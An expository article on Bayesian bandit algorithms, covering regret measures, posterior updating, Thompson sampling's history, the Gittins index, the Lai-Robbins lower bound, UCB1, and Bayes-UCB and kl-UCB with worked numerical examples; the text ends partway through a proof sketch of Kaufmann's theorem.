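# Bayesian upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling: exploring with posterior quantiles and draws, and what changes when the data are fixed

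## The bandit problem, posterior beliefs and regret

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options of unknown value, in which each choice gives information about the chosen option but not the others. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payout rates and must decide which one to play each time. A doctor assigning patients to experimental treatments faces the same problem, as does a website choosing which advertisement to show.

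In two well-known Bayesian rules for the problem, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward and updates it as results come in. Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper, draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the option with the largest draw. Bayes-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") takes the option whose distribution has the highest upper quantile, a value that the true average probably does not exceed. Both rules assume that the learner can keep experimenting. In the offline problem, where the learner has only a fixed set of old records, the usual advice is nearly the opposite.

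The standard model has K options, called arms. Arm i gives rewards from a fixed distribution with mean μᵢ, which the learner does not know. In each round from 1 to T, the learner picks one arm and receives one independent reward from it. The highest mean is μ⋆, the gap between the best arm and arm i is Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ, and Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the learner has picked arm i by round T. In the simplest version, every reward is a success (1) or a failure (0), so an arm's mean is its probability of success.

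### Why a learner must sometimes choose an arm that looks worse

The obvious strategy, called greedy, always takes the arm with the best average so far, so an arm with an unlucky start may never be tried again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the classic two-arm case. The learner tries each arm once; the better arm fails and the worse arm succeeds. The learner then picks the worse arm for ever, because the better arm's average stays at 0 and the worse arm's average, which includes a success, can never fall to 0. If the true success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and in those runs the learner's expected reward is 0.1 lower per round than if it picked the better arm.

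More starting data help less than one might expect. With N initial trials of each arm, the chance that the better arm fails every one shrinks exponentially in N, so this argument soon becomes very weak. But the greedy learner can get stuck even when the better arm has some early successes. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that when the gap Δ is below a constant divided by √N and the means are not too close to 0 or 1, the learner never returns to the better arm with probability at least a constant times 1/√N. A hundred times as much starting data therefore reduces this lower bound only tenfold. The bound falls quickly once N grows well past 1/Δ², but by then the starting data usually identify the better arm anyway. Greedy choice can also work well where differences among users produce enough exploration by accident, or where a very large number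 of arms are nearly optimal, but neither condition helps with a handful of unrelated arms.

Not every unpromising arm is worth trying again, though. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), arms 1 and 2 have a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 has two successes in five trials. Arms 2 and 3 both average 0.4. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, so trying it again would be a waste. But if every mean between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, there is still about an 18% probability that arm 3's mean exceeds arm 1's average of 0.6. A trial of arm 3 probably gives up some reward now, but it may reveal a better arm for all the remaining rounds. To tell arms 2 and 3 apart, the learner also needs a measure of how uncertain each average is.

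### Regret

The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the expected reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time. Each pull of arm i loses Δᵢ on average, so

R(T; μ) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

With means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a learner who picks the second arm 50 times and the third 20 times has a regret of 5 + 4 = 9 successes. This is frequentist regret, the expected loss when the means are fixed at these values. The expectation averages only over the rewards and any randomness in the strategy. The greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to T, but good strategies do far better. For two arms, Banihashem and colleagues give the standard rate as log T times the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, up to a constant.

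Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over a prior distribution π, which describes the learner's beliefs about the means before any trial:

BR(T) = ∫ R(T; μ) π(μ) dμ.

Bayesian regret measures how much the strategy loses on average across the problems that the learner expects to meet. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, points out that the choice of strategy is separate from the choice of regret measure, so one can compute the frequentist regret of a rule built from Bayesian beliefs, or the Bayesian regret of a rule that uses none. A regret bound that holds uniformly over all means also bounds the average. The converse fails, because the average can be small even if the strategy loses heavily at means to which the prior gives little weight.

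The two measures can also look different over time. Russo and colleagues simulated a three-armed problem 10,000 times with means fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 10,000 times with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Loss per round was generally lower with the fixed means early on, because a random pick loses little when the arms have similar means. Later it was higher, because similar arms take longer to tell apart. Once there are data, one can also average the loss over the learner's posterior instead of the prior, which is natural when the dataset is fixed and a decision must be made.

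Sometimes only the last decision matters. If the learner runs n trials and then recommends an arm Jₙ, its simple regret is

r(n) = E[μ⋆ − μ(Jₙ)].

Simple regret measures how good the final choice is when rewards during the trials don't count. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease with the testing of a cosmetic cream. In the disease trial, every patient on the wrong treatment is a loss, so regret over the whole trial is the right measure. The cream's maker can test bad formulas freely and cares only about the one that goes on sale.

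Keeping regret low during the trials conflicts with making a good final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues studied problems with at least three success/failure arms, whose means are distinct and below 1, and strategies whose regret grows no faster than some function ε(n), whatever the arms. They proved that the simple regret of such a strategy is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n)) for some ordering of the arms, where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. If ε(n) is log n, the rate of the best strategies, simple regret can fall no faster than a negative power of n, whereas dividing the trials evenly makes it fall exponentially. A learner that keeps its regret low rarely tries arms that look bad, so it is slow to correct early mistakes about them. This result is for large n, but the same work found that for small and moderate n, strategies designed for low regret can give the better final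 recommendation.

### Updating beliefs

To form its beliefs, a Bayesian learner starts with a prior over an arm's mean, multiplies it by the probability of the observed rewards at each possible mean, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior. For success/failure rewards the convenient prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to

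u^(α−1) · (1−u)^(β−1)

for u between 0 and 1, and its mean is α/(α+β). If the arm's true mean is u, a run of s successes and f failures has probability u^s · (1−u)^f. Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, and the posterior is Beta(α+s, β+f). The learner therefore has nothing to do but count: each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and arms that it did not pick keep the distribution they had. Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, under which all means from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

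Gaussian (normally distributed) rewards have a similar shortcut. Suppose that rewards vary around the arm's mean with a known variance σ², and that the prior over that mean is normal with mean m and variance v. After n rewards with average x̄ the posterior is again normal, with

variance = 1 / (1/v + n/σ²)

mean = (m/v + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/v + n/σ²).

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and the posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the precision of the sample mean. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by their precisions. With a prior mean of 0, prior and reward variances of 1, and four rewards averaging 1.5, the posterior precision is 1 + 4 = 5, the posterior mean is 6/5 = 1.2, and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. When the prior and reward variances are fixed, the posterior variance depends only on the number of trials.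 In the Beta case, the width of the posterior also depends on the results. For a given number of trials, the posterior is narrowest when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail.

A small example shows most of what can go right or wrong with these beliefs. Two arms start from the uniform prior. Arm A has had 90 successes in 100 trials, and arm B has had one success in one trial.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
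|---|---|---|
| Successes / trials | 90 / 100 | 1 / 1 |
| Sample mean | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Posterior | Beta(91,11) | Beta(2,1) |
| Posterior mean | 0.892 | 0.667 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.031 | 0.236 |
| 5% quantile | 0.838 | 0.224 |
| 95% quantile | 0.938 | 0.975 |

Arm B has the higher sample mean, but arm A has the higher posterior mean. The uniform prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as adding one success and one failure to each arm's data. This barely changes arm A's estimate, which is based on a hundred trials, but it lowers arm B's from 1 to 2/3.

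### Quantiles, credible bounds and confidence bounds

The quantile of order p of a distribution is the value with probability p at or below it. Arm B's Beta(2,1) distribution has density 2u, so the probability that the mean is at most u is u², and the quantile of order p is √p. The 0.95 quantile is therefore √0.95 = 0.975, and the 0.05 quantile is √0.05 = 0.224.

A posterior quantile is a credible bound, which describes belief about an arm's mean. Given the uniform prior and one success, the probability that arm B's mean is at most 0.975 is 95%. A confidence bound instead treats the mean as fixed and the bound as varying between datasets. A procedure for computing 95% confidence bounds puts the bound on the correct side of the true mean at least 95% of the time over repeated datasets, whatever the true mean is.

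A confidence procedure's coverage rate is not the probability that one particular computed bound is correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two observations of a continuous quantity and reports the interval of all real numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether a computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Misreading is still common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence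 intervals*, describe a test of 562 Dutch students and researchers in which only about 2% rejected all six false statements about a 95% interval, although later critics faulted the questionnaire.

With only one trial, arm B's confidence and credible bounds differ substantially. A valid lower confidence bound with a 5% error rate is 0.05 after a success and 0 after a failure. It is wrong only if the true mean is below 0.05 and the trial succeeds, which has a probability of less than 5%. The corresponding credible bound after a success is much higher, at 0.224. If arm B's true mean were 0.2, one trial in five would succeed, and the credible bound would be too high each time, an error rate of 20%. The credible bound's 5% error rate holds on average over means drawn from the uniform prior, not for each mean separately. With arm A's hundred trials, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 0.836 for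 the exact lower confidence bound and 0.838 for the credible bound.

Bandit algorithms often use a cruder confidence bound, the sample mean plus or minus √(η/n), where n is the number of trials and η sets the confidence level. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed n, the true mean lies between the two limits with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η). At η = 1.5, which gives about 90%, the interval runs from 0.778 to 1 for arm A and from 0 to 1 for arm B, after cutting off values outside the possible range. In a bandit algorithm, n depends on the earlier rewards, and Kaufmann notes that a valid bound must account for this.

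Tighter bounds rely on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging, under the first, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities; for success rates p and q it is

d(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)),

so that d(0.9, 0.8) is about 0.037 and d(0.6, 0.5) only about 0.020. The same gap of 0.1 is easier to detect near the end of the scale. In Kaufmann's analysis the quantity exp(−n·d) appears on both sides of the statistical divide. If an arm's true mean is 0.8, the chance that 100 trials average 0.9 or more is at most exp(−100 × 0.0367), or about 0.026. Under the uniform prior, arm A's posterior density at 0.8 is also 0.026 times its peak, which lies at 0.9. Because the same exponential governs both, credible and confidence bounds tend to come out close together once an arm has many trials, even though they mean different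 things.

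## 1933 to 2002: Thompson's rule, the Gittins index and the first upper confidence bounds

### Thompson's two treatments

In 1933 William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, considered a doctor who has two treatments for one disease and a few results from each. He proposed choosing a treatment for each new patient at random, giving each treatment a probability equal to the probability that it is the better one, judging by the results so far. If the doctor instead used both equally up to some point and then rejected one entirely, many patients would receive the worse treatment in the meantime. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) quotes Thompson's hope for a "considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

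The hard part in 1933 was to compute that probability. Suppose that both success rates have uniform priors, and that treatment i has rᵢ successes and sᵢ failures in nᵢ patients. Thompson's exact formula is

P(μ₂ > μ₁ | data) = Σₐ C(r₁+r₂−a, r₁) · C(s₁+s₂+1+a, s₁) / C(n₁+n₂+2, n₁+1),

where a runs from 0 to r₂ and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take arm A from the earlier table, with 90 successes in 100 trials, as treatment 1, and arm B, with one success in one trial, as treatment 2. The sum has two terms, 1001 and 66, and the denominator is 5253, so arm B is better with probability 1067/5253, or about 0.203. Thompson's rule would give B to the next patient about one time in five. A computer can now skip the formula and take the arm with the larger posterior draw, because B's draw is the larger with exactly this probability.

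In a second paper, in 1935, Thompson gave a reason for matching each treatment's share of patients to the probability that it is better, instead of giving every patient the treatment more likely to be better. Let P be the probability that the first treatment is better, let Q = 1 − P, and let f(P) and f(Q) be the shares of patients who receive the first and second treatments. A patient receives the first treatment when it is worse with probability Q·f(P), and the second when it is worse with probability P·f(Q). These two risks are equal only if f(P) = P, and their total is then 2PQ.

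Thompson's rule makes the two risks equal, but it does not minimize their total. In the example the total is 2 × 0.203 × 0.797, or 0.32, whereas a doctor who always gave treatment A would be wrong with probability 0.20. The rule is therefore worse for the next patient, but it yields information that may help later ones. Thompson did not prove that this benefit outweighs the extra risk, and he gave no bound on the number of patients who would receive the worse treatment over a whole trial. Proofs of such bounds came only about eighty years later.

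### Robbins's two coins

Herbert Robbins restated the problem without a prior in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, according to Jacko (2019), *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*. In Robbins (1952), *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, a player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, and wins a dollar for each head. One rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. Over many tosses, this rule loses on average at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose up to 50 cents. However long the player continues, the average loss per toss does not fall to zero. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the player ends up using the better coin two-thirds of the time and losing 3.3 cents a toss.

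Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss does go to zero, for any two reward distributions with finite means. The player assigns each coin its own sparse set of rounds in advance and tosses it in those rounds regardless of earlier results. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced rounds guarantee that both averages converge to the true means, and they make up a vanishing share of the total. Robbins did not say how fast the loss could fall. Lai and Robbins (1985) later pointed out in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that the best schedule of forced rounds depends on the unknown means, so no schedule fixed in advance is best for every problem.

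### The exact Bayesian solution

A learner who has a prior and knows the number of rounds can, in principle, compute the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. The best choice in any round depends only on the posterior for each arm and the number of rounds left. In the last round, it is the arm with the highest posterior mean. In the round before, the learner adds each arm's posterior mean to the expected value of the best last choice, averaged over the results that arm might give, and chooses the arm with the highest total. Dynamic programming repeats this calculation backwards to the first round.

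Suppose that one arm has a known success rate of 0.55 and the other an unknown rate with a uniform prior. With one round left, the known arm is better, since the other has a posterior mean of only 0.5. With two rounds left, the expected total rewards are

known arm first: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.100

unknown arm first: 0.5 + ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 0.55 = 1.108.

A success raises the unknown arm's posterior mean to 2/3, and the learner stays with it. After a failure, the learner returns to the known arm. Being able to use the information once adds slightly more expected reward than the 0.05 lost on the first trial.

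The best policy never needs to randomise. In the same example, if the learner tosses a fair coin to decide the first choice, the expected total is the average of the two values, 1.104, which is below the better choice's 1.108. Any mixture of choices has an expected value between the values of the choices it mixes, so randomising never beats the best choice, and matches it only when the choices it mixes are tied. This holds at every step of the backward calculation, for any number of arms and rounds.

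Thompson's rule does not depend on the number of remaining rounds, so it is a heuristic and not the Bayesian optimum, even though it uses the same posterior. In the example, it chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.45, the chance that a uniform draw exceeds 0.55. This probability is the same with two rounds left, when the unknown arm is the better choice, and with one round left, when the information is worthless.

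Trials may have other reasons to randomise. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) points out that deterministic rules can increase the risk of selection bias, for instance if a doctor who can predict the next treatment chooses which patient to enrol. It also notes that these rules prevent the use of statistical tests based on the random assignment itself. The optimal policy maximises only the sum of rewards, which reflects neither concern.

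Exact solutions were hard to compute. Jacko quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". In 1964 a program on a Univac computer listed the optimal choices for 25 rounds. Problems with two success/failure arms are now easier to solve than their reputation suggests. Jacko solved them for up to 1,440 rounds on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and for up to 4,440 when only the first choice was needed. Adding arms makes the problem much larger. Over 100 rounds, two arms can produce about 4.6 million different sets of success and failure counts, and three arms about 1.7 billion.

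### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins, at first with D. M. Jones, found a version of the problem in which each arm can be evaluated separately. The number of rounds is infinite, and the reward in round t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is then an index rule, in which the learner computes one number for each arm from that arm's posterior alone and picks the arm with the largest number.

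Suppose a player can pay λ for each play of an arm, keep the rewards, and quit at any time. The arm's Gittins index is the highest λ at which starting is worthwhile.

Take an arm that either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal odds, and a discount factor of 0.9. The first play is worth 0.5 − λ on average and settles which kind of arm it is. If it pays 0, the player quits. If it pays 1, the player continues for ever, and the later plays are worth (1 − λ)(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9(1 − λ). The expected total is

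0.5 − λ + ½ · 9(1 − λ) = 5 − 5.5λ,

which is zero at λ = 0.909. This arm's mean reward is 0.5, but a learner should try it even if another arm is known to pay 0.9 every time. The difference of 0.409 is the value of being able to learn and then act on the result. With a discount factor of 0.5, so that the future matters much less, the index falls to 0.667.

This result depends on discounting. With a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, the optimal policy is not an index rule. One can still define a finite-horizon Gittins index by limiting the number of plays. In simulations with two success/failure arms and up to 70 rounds, Kaufmann found that choosing the arm with the highest such index came very close to the optimum. The index still took so much computation that the practical limit in that work was about 1,000 rounds.

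A discounted learner can also settle on the wrong arm for good. If the known arm in the example pays 0.95, above the index of 0.909, the optimal policy never tries the other arm, even though that arm has a probability of one half of paying 1 in every round. This is the right choice at that discount rate, but if the untried arm does pay 1, undiscounted frequentist regret grows by 0.05 a round without end.

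### How low can regret go?

Lai and Robbins asked how slowly regret can grow when a strategy has to work whatever the true means are. They considered strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T at every set of means. This excludes a learner who always picks arm 1, for example, and has no regret at all when arm 1 happens to be best. For success/failure arms and several other families of distributions, they proved that any such strategy must take each inferior arm i often enough that

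lim inf E[Nᵢ(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) as T → ∞,

where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence defined earlier. Multiplying by the gaps gives a bound on regret:

lim inf R(T; μ) / ln T ≥ Σᵢ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ⋆), summed over the inferior arms.

With means of 0.9 and 0.8, the divergence is

d(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444.

The order of the two means matters, since d(0.9, 0.8) is only 0.037. The worse arm's mean comes first because the learner has to judge from that arm's rewards whether it could be as good as the best arm. In the long run, the learner must take the worse arm about 22.5 · ln T times, which gives a regret of 2.25 · ln T. Over a million rounds, that is about 311 trials of the worse arm and 31 lost successes.

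The proof compares this problem with another in which the second arm's mean is slightly above 0.9. A learner who neglects the second arm in that other problem loses a little in almost every round, so a strategy that works for all means can neglect it only with a probability of roughly 1/T. In the original problem, the rewards from n trials of the second arm are typically about exp(n·d) times as probable under a mean of 0.8 as under one just above 0.9. If n is well below (ln T)/d, this factor is well below T, so neglecting the second arm must be improbable in the original problem too.

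The bound describes only very long runs. At T = 10, the formula gives 52 trials of the worse arm, which is impossible in ten rounds. Kaufmann found the bound "quite pessimistic" even for large T.

Lai and Robbins also built a rule that reaches the bound. It tracks a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with a reasonable share of the trials, and considers the arms in turn. The learner takes the arm under consideration if its upper confidence bound is at least the leader's estimated mean, and otherwise takes the leader. When this rule explores depends on the data, whereas Robbins's earlier rule explored at times fixed in advance.

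### Lai's link to the Bayesian optimum

In 1987 Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed simpler rules for a known number of rounds T and proved them asymptotically optimal from both the Bayesian and the frequentist point of view. One of them gives arm i the index

the largest q for which Nᵢ · d(μ̂ᵢ, q) ≤ ln(T/Nᵢ),

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average so far and Nᵢ its number of trials. (Lai assumed a known range for the means that stops short of the extremes, and searched for q inside it.) In words, the index is the highest mean that the data do not yet make too implausible, and the standard of plausibility gets stricter as the arm's trials add up. For arm A and T = 1,000, it is about 0.952.

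Lai showed that the Bayesian regret of any strategy grows at least as fast as a prior-dependent constant times ln² T, and that this index rule attains the same constant. The second logarithm comes from nearly equal arms, because averaging the factor 1/Δ in the regret over a prior that allows very small gaps Δ contributes another ln T. For K success/failure arms with uniform priors, Kaufmann calculated the constant as (K − 1)/(K + 1), so the best possible Bayesian regret for two arms is about ⅓ · ln² T.

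This result connected dynamic programming with upper confidence bounds. Dynamic programming gives the exact Bayesian optimum but takes a lot of computation. Lai's index needs only an average and a count for each arm, and no prior beyond the range of the means, yet over a long enough run it has the same regret to leading order. The finite-horizon Gittins index, which is computed from the value of information, is also close to an upper confidence bound when many rounds remain. Approximations to it then take nearly the same form as Lai's index, with the number of remaining rounds in place of T.

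### UCB1

These guarantees were asymptotic, and the early indices could be hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified an index that Rajeev Agrawal had published in 1995 and proved a bound for every number of rounds, with no assumption about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1. Their rule, UCB1, takes each arm once and then always takes the arm with the largest

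μ̂ᵢ + √(2 · ln t / Nᵢ),

where t is the number of rounds so far. The square root is the cruder confidence allowance from the previous section, √(η/n), with η = 2 · ln t. For a fixed number of trials, the chance that an arm's average errs by more than this in a given direction is at most t⁻⁴. An arm's index falls as it collects trials and creeps up while the learner ignores it, so no arm is ever out of the running for good.

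After the 101 trials in the earlier table, UCB1 gives arm A an index of 0.9 + 0.304 = 1.204 and arm B an index of 1 + 3.038 = 4.038, so it chooses B. Even if B's average later fell to 0.5, UCB1 would return to A only after about 20 trials of B. UCB1's allowance is looser than Lai's, since it puts A's bound at 1.204, above the maximum possible success rate of 1, while Lai's bound is 0.952.

The proof is short. UCB1 can take an inferior arm only if the best arm's upper bound has fallen below its true mean, or the inferior arm's average is too high by more than its allowance, or twice that allowance exceeds the gap. The first two are rare enough that their probabilities add up to a constant over all rounds. The third is impossible once the arm has had 8 · ln T / Δᵢ² trials. Hence

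E[Nᵢ(T)] ≤ 8 · ln T / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3.

For means of 0.9 and 0.8, this guarantee allows about 800 · ln T trials of the worse arm, about 35 times the Lai-Robbins figure. It is uninformative until about 7,100 rounds, because before then it exceeds the loss from always choosing the worse arm.

In practice the allowance can be smaller. Auer and colleagues ran seven success/failure problems, including this pair of means, for 100,000 rounds each. They found that a variant of UCB1 that shrinks the allowance when an arm's rewards vary little did substantially better than the original in essentially all of them, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. A later version of Robbins's forced trials picks an arm at random with a probability that falls like 1/t. It almost always did best when well tuned, but its results deteriorated quickly when it was not, and its guarantee requires knowing a lower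 bound on the gap.

A more complicated rule from the same work, UCB2, brings the leading term close to ln T / (2Δᵢ²). In the example, this is 50 · ln T trials of the worse arm, still more than twice the Lai-Robbins figure of 22.5 · ln T. UCB2's allowance ignores the shape of the reward distribution. Later rules that account for it, such as kl-UCB and Bayes-UCB, match the Lai-Robbins figure.

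## From 2009: choosing the arm with the highest posterior quantile

Bayes-UCB takes its allowance for uncertainty from the posterior, so the allowance depends on how often an arm has succeeded as well as on the number of trials, which is all that UCB1 uses. After the same number of trials, the posterior quantile is closer to the mean for an arm that nearly always succeeds than for one that succeeds half the time.

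*On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2011) presented the rule for success/failure arms as a substitute for the finite-horizon Gittins index that takes less computation. Older "interval estimation" methods had also ranked arms by quantiles, but at a fixed level and with no analysis of regret. *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2012) extended the rule to other models, including Gaussian arms with unknown variance and arms whose rewards depend on shared features. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues had already circulated GP-UCB, a closely related rule for correlated arms, in 2009.

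### The rule and its rising level

After t rounds, the learner gives arm i the index

qᵢ(t) = the quantile of order 1 − 1/(t · (ln t)^c) of arm i's posterior,

where c is a constant. The learner takes the arm with the highest index, observes a reward, updates that arm's posterior and repeats the calculation with t + 1 in place of t. The factor (ln t)^c is there for the proofs. In practice people usually set c = 0, and an arm's mean then exceeds its index with posterior probability 1/t.

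Arms A and B from the earlier table have had 101 trials between them, so the level is 1 − 1/101, or 0.9901. Arm B's index is √0.9901 = 0.995 and arm A's is 0.952, so the learner tries B. If B fails, its posterior becomes Beta(2,2) and its index drops to 0.942. Arm A's index is still 0.952, so the learner goes back to A. B's index then rises slowly without new data, because the level keeps rising. If A keeps succeeding nine times in ten, B gets its next trial about thirty rounds later.

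With a fixed level, B might never get that trial. Suppose the learner always uses the 95% quantile, and two new arms have success rates of 0.9 and 0.8. If the better arm fails on its first trial, its index falls to 0.776 and stays there until the learner tries it again. The other arm's index settles near 0.8 with more trials. Unless an unlucky run takes that index below 0.776 on the way, the learner never returns to the better arm and loses 0.1 per round. With the rising level, the better arm's index after that one failure is 1 − 1/√t, which reaches 0.9 at t = 100. By then the other arm, with about 79 successes in 99 trials, has an index of 0.88, so the learner tries the better arm again.

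### From posterior tails to kl-UCB

How quickly the level should rise depends on how quickly the posterior's tail falls. For success/failure arms with a uniform prior there is an exact way to see this. When α and β are whole numbers, Beta(α, β) is the distribution of the α-th smallest of α + β − 1 uniform random numbers. Arm A's Beta(91,11) posterior is therefore the distribution of the 91st smallest of 101 such numbers. That number exceeds x when at most 90 of the 101 fall below x, so

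P(A's mean > x | data) = P(at most 90 successes in 101 trials with success rate x).

For x above 0.9, the right side is at most exp(−100 · d(0.9, x)), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

For other rewards and priors, Kaufmann starts from the posterior density after n trials with average x̄, which is proportional to the prior density at u times exp(−n · d(x̄, u)). Beyond a point v above the average, this density falls so fast that values close to v contribute most of the tail. Kaufmann proved that the probability above v lies between

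(a/n) · exp(−n · d(x̄, v)) and b · √n · exp(−n · d(x̄, v)),

where a and b are constants that depend on the prior and the family of rewards. To find the quantile of order 1 − 1/t, one sets the tail equal to 1/t and takes logarithms. Apart from terms of order ln n, the answer is the v at which

n · d(x̄, v) = ln t.

This is also the definition of a frequentist index, kl-UCB, which Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analysed without any prior. Its value for arm i is

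the largest q for which Nᵢ · d(μ̂ᵢ, q) ≤ ln t + c · ln ln t.

In *Kullback–Leibler Upper Confidence Bounds for Optimal Sequential Allocation* (2013), Cappé, Garivier and colleagues later developed kl-UCB into a general method for several classes of reward distributions. For success/failure arms with a uniform prior, the Bayes-UCB index never exceeds the kl-UCB index when both use the same c.

Both indices lead to the Lai-Robbins rate by the same argument. After many trials of an inferior arm, its average is close to μᵢ, and the best arm's index is rarely much below μ⋆. The learner takes the inferior arm only if that arm's index also reaches about μ⋆, which requires Nᵢ · d(μᵢ, μ⋆) ≤ ln t. It therefore rarely takes the arm again after about ln T / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) trials of it. For means of 0.8 and 0.9, this is the 22.5 · ln T from the previous section.

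The same calculation gives how fast the level should rise. If the level were 1 − 1/t², the learner would try each inferior arm about 2 · ln T / d times, twice as often as necessary. If it were 1 − 1/√t, the count would be half the Lai-Robbins minimum, but the learner would lose heavily under some other set of means. An exponent of 1, which makes the level 1 − 1/t, is the smallest that avoids such losses.

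A popular variant, kl-UCB+, replaces ln t with ln(t/Nᵢ). Lai's 1987 index uses the same term, but with the horizon in place of the current round t. The table compares the four indices for arms A and B, with c = 0, before and after B's failure.

| | A, t = 101 | B, t = 101 | A, after B fails | B, after B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.204 | 4.038 | 1.204 | 2.651 |
| kl-UCB | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
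| Bayes-UCB | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| kl-UCB+ | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.995 |

All four rules first try B, but only Bayes-UCB returns to A after one failure. kl-UCB would return only after a second. The agreement between posterior quantiles and kl-UCB therefore applies to arms with many trials. With two trials, the uniform prior still has a large influence, and here it makes Bayes-UCB leave B sooner. That helps if B is worse, but if B is better, it delays finding that out.

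### Kaufmann's theorem

The argument above treats averages as if they were already close to the true means. Kaufmann gave a full proof that covers any one-parameter exponential family, a class that includes success/failure rewards, Poisson counts and Gaussian rewards with known variance. The priors on the arms must be independent, each with a positive density over the whole range of possible means, and c must be at least 7. The learner must also know an interval strictly inside that range which contains all the true means. If a sample average falls outside the interval, the learner moves it to the nearer end before computing the posterior. For success/failure arms the interval could run from 0.001 to 0.999, so this step seldom changes much. Under these conditions, for every inferior arm i and every ε > 0,

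E[Nᵢ(T)] ≤ (1 + ε) · ln T / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) + O(√(ln T)).

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Bayes-UCB matches the Lai-Robbins bound in the limit. The 2011 proof had covered only success/failure arms with uniform priors, though it required only c ≥ 5.

To sketch the proof, let arm 1 be the best and let g be a small margin that shrinks as t grows. If the learner takes arm i, then either arm i's index is at least μ₁ − g, or arm 1's index is below μ₁ − g.

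When arm i's index is at least μ₁ − g, the upper bound on the posterior tail implies that

Nᵢ · d(μ̂ᵢ, μ₁ − g) ≤ ln T + c · ln ln T + ½ · ln Nᵢ + constant.

Once arm i has had slightly more than ln T / d(μᵢ, μ₁) trials, this can hold only if its observed average is well above its true mean. The probability of such a high average falls exponentially with further trials, so these rounds add little to the total.

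It is harder to show that arm 1's index is rarely too low. The lower bound on the posterior tail contains a factor of 1/n, so the index can fall below μ₁ − g when

N₁ · d(μ̂₁, μ₁ − g) ≥ ln(t · (ln t)^c / N₁) + constant.

Dividing by N₁ lowers this threshold, which makes the failure condition easier to meet when arm 1 has many trials. Kaufmann therefore splits the argument at (ln t)⁴ trials. Below that number, dividing lowers the threshold by at most 4 · ln ln t. With c = 7, at least 3 · ln ln t remains, so the probability of failure is roughly 1/(t · ln t). Summed over all rounds, this grows only like ln ln T. Above (ln t)⁴ trials, the probability that arm 1's average is as low as μ₁ − g is at most 1/t², because Kaufmann chose g so that d(μ₁ − g, μ₁) = 1/ln t.

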